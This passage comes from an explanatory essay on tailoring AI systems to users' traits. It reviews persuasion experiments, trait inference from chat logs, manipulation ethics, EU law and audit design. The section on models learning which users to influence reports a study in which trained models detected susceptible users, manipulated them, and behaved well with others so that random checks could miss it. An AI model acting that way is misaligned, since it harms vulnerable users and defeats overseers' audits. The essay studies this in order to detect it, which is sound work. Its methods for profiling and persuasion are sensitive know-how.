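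Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds diluted the argument. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and an analogy from someone's hobby doesn't help show whether a flood budget is too high. Tailoring added the same number of words in both tones, so length can't explain why it hurt only the neutral assistant. Personal references may have seemed out of place in an otherwise impersonal answer, but the researchers did not test this.

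They also measured the Big Five traits with a ten-item questionnaire, and none predicted the change in confidence. Agreeable people reported more trust in the assistant but were less likely to end up rejecting the budget (p = 0.032). Agreeableness and reported trust could therefore have been misleading guides to who would follow this assistant. The researchers did not test whether any trait changed the effect of tailoring or warmth.

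### Stock advice fitted to circumstances or personality

Rahman, Cowan and Desai reported a much clearer effect of a profile in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026). They asked 240 Americans with experience of the stock market to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking, before ranking them again. The companies were real and comparably attractive, so several rankings were defensible.

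The researchers varied two kinds of personalization separately, style and context. For style, they converted a participant's Big Five scores into instructions about tone, reply length, punctuation and hedging. For example, an extraverted participant got an energetic AI that used exclamation marks. For context, the AI received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and values, and had to connect every reply to a fact about the participant's life. All versions of the AI received the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so the experiment tests what a profile adds when the AI already has someone's opinion.

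The published totals imply the following shares of people who changed their ranking.

| | Plain style | Style fitted to personality |
|---|---|---|
| No demographic or value profile | 27% | 43% |
| Arguments fitted to the profile | 55% | 63% |

Overall, fitting arguments to the profile raised the share from 35% to 59% (odds ratio 2.76, 95% interval 1.62 to 4.68). It also moved people further towards the AI's ranking. On a scale that adds up how many places each company moved, people started about 2.6 places from the AI on average and moved 1.5 places closer with the profile, compared with 1.0 without it.

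The researchers rotated through all six possible rankings regardless of who the participant was, so the AI could use one person's age or income to support ranking company A first and a similar person's to support ranking it last. The profile therefore made the AI more persuasive without giving it better grounds for its recommendation.

Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. Their ratings shifted towards the AI's preferences by almost the same amount with the profile (27.6 points) as without it (27.4). A small change of mind can reorder three similar companies, so the effect on real investments might be smaller than the rankings suggest.

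Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness about the same with and without the profile, even though the profile changed their rankings. A system that monitors for high trust ratings, like the one that triggers counter-arguments in *Adjust for Trust*, would probably have missed the extra influence. But participants noticed it, rating the AI's influence on them at an average of 5.2 on a seven-point scale with the profile, up from 4.5 without it.

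Less experienced investors moved further towards the AI's ranking than more experienced ones, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable sign that either kind of personalization worked better on one group than the other. With only 88 people in the more experienced group, they could have missed a sizeable difference.

### Why the experiments disagree

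The harbour and stock experiments used the same language model, but the personal details were more relevant in the stock experiment, because income, age and priorities can matter to an investor while a person's hobby is irrelevant to the cost of a flood barrier. Rahman and colleagues also gave their AI the participant's first ranking and told it to address the disagreement, while the harbour assistant wasn't given the participant's decision. Both assistants mentioned personal details openly, so openness alone is unlikely to explain the different results.

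The comparison supports Teeny and Matz's 2024 argument, as described by Yazan and colleagues, that a message fitted to a characteristic should persuade only people who care about that characteristic. Teeny and Matz expected richer psychological information, such as personality or moral values, to work better than demographics. The stock experiment supplied demographics and values together, so it can't show which mattered.

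Sample size also explains some of the disagreement. In the harbour study, changes in confidence had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation, a sample of 407 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 7 points, but detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 18,000 people. The harbour result is therefore compatible with the small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

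Small average effects can matter to someone who sends millions of messages. If a political campaign reaches 10 million people, and tailoring messages to their profiles changes the decisions of one in 1,000, it changes 10,000 decisions. That calculation applies only if the tailored messages persuade more people than the best untailored message would.

### Matching the assistant's personality to the user's

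The style condition in the stock experiment is a recent test of targeting by measured personality traits, though it changed only how the AI spoke. People who got the fitted style changed their rankings more often than people who got the plain style (53% against 41%), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Their final rankings were also no closer to the AI's. If the style had an effect, it may have made people reconsider without moving them in any particular direction.

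The style manipulation was also weak. Participants with the fitted style rated it only half a point more similar to their own on a seven-point scale, whereas fitting the arguments raised perceived tailoring by more than two points. The comparison group got a flat style instead of one meant for a different personality, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a matching style from the effect of a livelier one.

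Earlier research found similar results. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Ruijten in which a dominant system was more persuasive but less liked. Matching the system's manner to the user's personality improved people's opinions of it but did not make it more persuasive. In a study by Genç and colleagues on charitable giving, an AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent it seemed but not how much people donated.

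An assistant's personality can affect users' trust even when it isn't matched to their own. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 140 older adults watched illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant called Robin gave a man reminders and emergency warnings. Participants who heard a highly agreeable Robin trusted it more than those who heard a disagreeable one (rank correlation 0.33) and said they would rely on it more (0.31). Both versions cited the same facts, so the difference in trust came from the wording. The study did not match Robin's personality to the participants', and they made no decisions with its help.

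Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026), in *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, gave 14 software developers three versions of a coding assistant: a cautious one that checked its work and warned of risks, a confident one that proposed alternatives, and the ordinary one. Average trust did not differ significantly between the versions, but the developers' preferences varied. Seven preferred the confident version, three the cautious one and one the ordinary one, while the other three had no clear favourite or disliked all of them. Four of the 14 found the confident version reckless.

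Garg and colleagues conclude that adapting the assistant to each person may work better than using one personality for everyone. They did not measure the developers' own traits, so their results can't show that a personality test would predict which version each developer prefers. Letting people choose a version in the settings would meet their preferences without a trait profile.

### Models that learn which users to influence

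In all of these experiments, researchers decided what the system should know and how to use it, but a model can also learn through training to treat people differently. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise the susceptible users and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

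Clues in the conversation and a reward for pleasing the user were enough for this to happen, without a designer choosing a trait or writing a questionnaire. The researchers built the susceptibility into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model could detect it in real people or whether it would correspond to any personality trait.

Average results can be misleading. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random check of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the check includes two such users, the model could still appear to behave well 98% of the time. Auditors would be more likely to find the problem if they deliberately tested the model with users who differ in how susceptible they are.

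## When trait profiling becomes manipulation

A company that knows Ruth readily trusts its system can use that knowledge to help or harm her. Suppose the system estimates how likely each answer is to be right and normally puts a warning on the doubtful ones. One version of the interface keeps the warnings and also has Ruth enter her own answer before she sees a doubtful one. Another removes the warnings because they slow people down and the company expects Ruth won't miss them. Both versions use the same profile, so having the profile doesn't explain why removing the warnings is wrong.

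Ruth will probably make more mistakes without the warnings, but an accidental software fault could have the same result. Removing them on purpose also misleads her. Suppose the system gets 70 of 100 answers right. It normally puts warnings on 40 answers, 16 of which are right, so 54 of the 60 answers without warnings are right, or 90%. Anyone who knows how the product normally works will take an answer without a warning as reliable. Ruth sees no warnings at all, and only 70% of her answers are right. The company has told her nothing false, but she can't see that a missing warning means less for her than for other users.

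### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Someone who persuades offers reasons openly, and someone who coerces leaves only one acceptable option. In both cases the other person knows what is happening. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, or undermines assumptions they can usually rely on, such as Ruth's assumption about unmarked answers.

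They give three marks of a manipulative practice: the influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and it targets particular people. Removing Ruth's warnings has all three. Only the first is strictly necessary. Closer targeting makes the influence more effective and so more worrying. The manipulator must also intend to hide the influence, so a software fault that deleted the warnings would not be manipulation.

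The company might reply that Ruth would have ignored the warnings anyway. Susser and colleagues accept that influence manipulates someone only if it affects how that person decides, which outsiders can rarely establish. They therefore judge the practice by what a reasonable person would expect it to do. They also think manipulation can interfere with how someone decides even if the decision stays the same.

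The company's reply is also factually weak. If a profile splits users at the median and sorts 60% of them correctly, 40% of those who lose their warnings belong in the warier half.

Susser and colleagues see the deeper harm as one to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. The legal scholar Ryan Calo worries more about people being influenced by someone whose interests differ from theirs. Both concerns apply to the missing warnings, but either can arise without the other.

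### Friction that the user doesn't know is personal

Suppose the company asks Ruth to answer first and her accuracy improves, but it never tells her that a trait score triggered the request. *Online Manipulation* describes a similar case, in which someone who loves martinis agrees that they shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Their friends secretly arrange for them to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say the friends manipulated this person, even though the decision was better by the person's own standards.

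Ruth can see more than the martini drinker could, because the request is on her screen and she can guess that it is meant to make her think. But she can't see that other users aren't shown it, or why she is.

The definition doesn't clearly settle Ruth's case. If hiddenness is enough, the secret targeting may count as manipulation. But Susser and colleagues also say that nudges, which are changes to how options are presented, are manipulative if they are hidden and exploit vulnerabilities. Asking Ruth to answer first tries to correct a weakness rather than exploit it. Their shorter paper from the same year, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes exploitation in the definition itself. Even there, they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it uses a bias that customers don't notice, though they say such a nudge may still be justified.

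Undisclosed friction of this kind seems a small wrong, and the company could correct it with one sentence on the screen. A delay with a false explanation is worse. The "AI is thinking" message in *Adjust for Trust* was untrue because the AI was simulated. Researchers can tell participants the truth afterwards, but in a product the same message would be deception, which Susser and colleagues treat as a form of manipulation.

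### Open targeting that makes decisions worse

Suppose an investment app tells a user that it has chosen its arguments to suit their age, income and personality, then recommends a fund with unusually high fees. In another martini case, friends openly put drinks in front of someone who should not have one. Susser and colleagues say this person has not been manipulated, because they can see the temptation and weigh it. The app is equally open about its targeting, so by the same reasoning it has persuaded its user with bad reasons but has not manipulated them.

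Awareness may not protect people much, however. Participants in the stock-ranking experiment noticed the profile's extra influence and still changed their rankings more often.

Other philosophers, such as Robert Noggle, define manipulation more broadly. Susser and colleagues describe his account as covering any attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, such as wanting only what one has reason to want. By that definition, the app might well be manipulative. Whichever definition a designer accepts, the app is a problem because it leaves its user worse off. But a company that checks only for hidden targeting would approve it.

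### Reassurance from a company that profits from use

Wary users present a different difficulty, because a company that earns more when people follow its advice may also be helping them. Suppose Tom receives 100 pieces of advice and accepts 40, of which 35 are right. The company then shows him a general message about how well the system performs, and he starts accepting 40% of the advice he used to reject. He now accepts 49 right pieces of advice instead of 35, and 15 wrong ones instead of 5. His correct decisions rise from 60 to 64, while the number of times he follows the system rises from 40 to 64.

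Tom has accepted 14 more right pieces of advice and 10 more wrong ones. He gains if all errors are equally harmful, but loses if following wrong advice is more than 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, which it easily could be in medicine or investing. The company earns the same whether the advice he accepts is right or wrong, so it has little reason to check whether he benefits.

The company could instead show Tom the system's record only on the kinds of cases it handles well. That would give him evidence to tell right advice from wrong, but it would probably earn the company less.

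Whether the general message is manipulative depends partly on its hidden purpose. Susser and colleagues discuss graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, which most people correctly see as an attempt to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though the warnings were true. Tom will assume he sees the reassurance because the evidence supports it, but he will be wrong if he sees it because his profile marks him as a reluctant customer.

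### The objection that every interface influences people

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudging, point out that somebody has to arrange the options people choose from. A cafeteria, for example, must put some food at eye level. Similarly, a system makes its advice easier for Ruth to accept if it shows the advice immediately than if it asks her to answer first. Since no arrangement is neutral, objecting to one of them may seem arbitrary.

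Susser and colleagues reply that people can usually understand the influences around them and take them into account. They add that online manipulation differs from the general influence of society because it uses information about a particular person and benefits a party that is easy to identify.

Targeting can't be the whole difference, though. A doctor who explains a risk differently to each patient is also targeting, and Susser and colleagues accept that a hidden influence can manipulate a whole population at once. The stronger part of their reply is about what people can find out. In one of their examples, the ride-hailing company Uber sent drivers messages such as a reminder that they were $10 short of $330. They judge that this was pressure but not manipulation, because drivers could recognize the pressure. If the app secretly timed the messages to a driver's unpaid bills, manipulation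 would become a concern. The message could be the same in both cases, just as Ruth's profile is the same in both versions of the interface.

### How well a system can infer traits from text

Companies can profile users without a questionnaire because language models can estimate personality from what people write. For the largest recent test on real chatbot use, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained text classifiers to sort each person into one of three levels on each Big Five trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, or about 48% correct if the baseline were one in three.

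The news report *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a highest accuracy of 61%. This is the maximum across several traits and types of conversation, so it is higher than the typical result. The classifiers did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer histories.

Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, tested language models without special training for the task. GPT-5.4-mini read 2,468 stream-of-consciousness essays, averaging 672 words, and labelled each writer high or low on each trait. The labels' correlations with the writers' questionnaire results ranged from 0.12 for neuroticism to 0.22 for conscientiousness. Results were weaker for shorter texts. With single Facebook posts averaging 17 words, only 4 of 50 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce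 two or three.

Older results were somewhat higher. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Peters and Matz obtained correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook posts. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot did much better at inferring personality when it was told to draw out relevant information than when it held a natural conversation.

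The last column of this table estimates how often each method would place a person in the correct half of users. Most of the estimates use the sorting formula from earlier. Those for the essays are based on the published agreement scores and the assumption that the writers split evenly on each trait.

| Text | Correlation with questionnaire | People sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, 2026 | 0.12 to 0.22 | 52–61% |
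| Facebook posts, older models | 0.29 to 0.33 | 59–61% |
| Natural conversation, 2024 | 0.22 on average | 57% |
| Conversation meant to reveal personality, 2024 | 0.44 on average | 65% |

The essay correlations look weaker than they are because both the questionnaire results and the model's answers were only "high" or "low". With full scores, they would be roughly 0.18 to 0.34, close to the older results.

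Harbison and Goel conclude that the associations in the essays they studied were too weak to classify individuals reliably. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, are more optimistic. They had seven commercial models score people's personalities from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better, and averaging the seven models' scores gave the closest agreement. Agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings is a useful standard for research, but friends also often misjudge each other's personalities.

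Since tailoring broke even at 60% in the earlier example, most of these methods would add little or do harm. An advertiser can profit from weaker guesses because misjudging someone usually loses it only a sale, while a designer who removes a warning for the wrong person may cause a serious error. Desmarais reports a similar distinction from the ChatGPT study, whose researchers considered the risk to individuals quite small but warned of manipulation on a large scale.

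### What chat histories reveal besides personality

Some personal details are easier to infer than traits. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or religion, then used a language model, Llama 3.3, to infer each person's country, gender and age group. On a score where 1 is perfect, it achieved 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

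As the stock-ranking experiment suggests, such details may be more useful to a persuader than personality.

The errors also followed stereotypes. The model tended to guess that people who wrote about technical topics were male and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It misclassified half of the women as men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. If a designer tailored interfaces to such guesses, women who write about programming would repeatedly get the wrong interface, and an average accuracy figure would not show this.

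Conversations about health can reveal a lot about a person. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation, including social, economic and clinical ones. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between models' ratings of short diaries and self-reported psychiatric symptoms. Someone looking for a weakness to exploit might learn more from signs of depression or debt than from an agreeableness score.

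Yazan and colleagues describe how ChatGPT and Claude let users enter details such as their occupation, interests and values, and store memories about them to shape later answers. These features don't require a personality score, and many people presumably want an assistant that remembers their job. But an assistant could also use these memories to estimate users' traits without showing them the estimates.

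### What European law covers

Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences, reliability or behaviour. Scoring a user's traits fits this definition whether the score comes from a questionnaire or chat history, and whether the company uses it to add a check or remove a warning.

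Under Article 21, people can object to profiling. A company that profiles someone for direct marketing must stop when they object. If it profiles them for another purpose based on its "legitimate interests", they must give grounds related to their own situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. Ruth is unlikely to object to a profile if she can't see its effect.

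Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The system hides the warning automatically, but the effect may be too small to qualify. Hiding a warning on a film recommendation would not qualify, but hiding one on an assessment of a possible melanoma might. A company could also argue that Ruth makes the final decision herself.

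Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include personality, so exploiting a user's high propensity to trust does not by itself fall under this rule. It might if the user trusts readily because they are a young child or have a cognitive impairment.

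Article 5(1)(a) fits Ruth's case better because it doesn't depend on a list of vulnerabilities. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines list highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data as an example of manipulation.

Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Hidden friction that improves Ruth's decisions would therefore fall outside Article 5, and so would missing warnings that cost her a few euros in a shopping app. Susser and colleagues require no such harm, and by their account the missing warnings are plainly manipulative.

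### What each safeguard would catch

The simplest safeguard is to let users choose. Ruth could switch on a setting that asks for her answer whenever the system is unsure, and the company would need neither a trait score nor a hidden rule. But people often prefer designs that help them less, as the friction experiments showed. Someone who asks for short answers without fuss may also still want warnings, so a designer should make style and warnings separate choices.

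Disclosing the tailoring would resolve the problem of undisclosed friction and make the missing warnings much harder to defend. Few companies would be willing to tell users, "We show you fewer warnings because you tend to believe us." Sunstein asks how much an influencer has to reveal, and whether a government must explain the psychology behind its cigarette warnings. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only a rough understanding of why the influence is there. By that standard, Ruth would need to know that her interface differs from other people's, what information the company used to change it, and whose interests the change serves. A general statement about "personalised experiences" would not give her any of this information.

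Disclosure does little to address the problem with the investment app, which was open about its targeting. There is also little evidence about which uses people would accept. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that earlier research showed that models can infer personal information from conversations, but not how users judge those inferences.

Limits on reuse would stop a company from passing the score that adjusts Ruth's warnings to its advertising department. European data protection law already has a purpose limitation principle. But a purpose as broad as "adapting warnings to the user" covers both adding and removing them, so a useful limit would have to allow only changes meant to improve the user's decisions. The company could also discard the score and infer a new one from Ruth's messages. Removing revealing words from the stored text would protect her only partly.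 When Harbison and Goel masked topics and demographic details in the essays they studied, the correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to 0.12, but the one for agreeableness stayed at 0.15.

Storing the profile on the user's device would make it harder to sell, leak or combine with other data. It wouldn't protect Ruth from the app itself, which could read the profile and remove the warnings on her phone. The company can also rebuild the profile from her conversations if they still go to its servers.

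These safeguards govern what the company knows and says, so they don't show whether tailoring improves users' decisions. Testing that requires an audit that uses cases with known answers and randomly assigns users in each trait group to the tailored or the standard interface. The hypothetical results below show what an auditor would need to see. As before, each user receives 70 correct pieces of advice and 30 incorrect ones.

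| Users and interface | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, standard warnings | 66 | 21 | 70% | 6% | 75 |
| Trusting, added check | 64 | 12 | 40% | 9% | 82 |
| Trusting, warnings removed | 67 | 28 | 93% | 4% | 69 |
| Wary, standard warnings | 35 | 5 | 17% | 50% | 60 |
| Wary, general reassurance | 49 | 15 | 50% | 30% | 64 |
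| Wary, record shown where the system is strong | 55 | 6 | 20% | 21% | 79 |

An auditor who measured only under-reliance would approve of removing the warnings, because under-reliance falls from 6% to 4%. If the auditor measured only correct decisions, they would approve of the general reassurance and miss the threefold rise in over-reliance. Reporting both under-reliance and over-reliance exposes each problem and shows that wary users could have had most of the benefit with little of the harm.

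Such an audit would pass the undisclosed friction because it measures only results, so a company would need disclosure as well. The audit would also have to be fairly large. If individual over-reliance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a rise of 5 points takes about 400 people per interface in each trait group. The auditor should group people by a separate measure of the trait as well as by the company's profile. Otherwise, the average of the wrong group would hide the results of people whom the profile misjudged.
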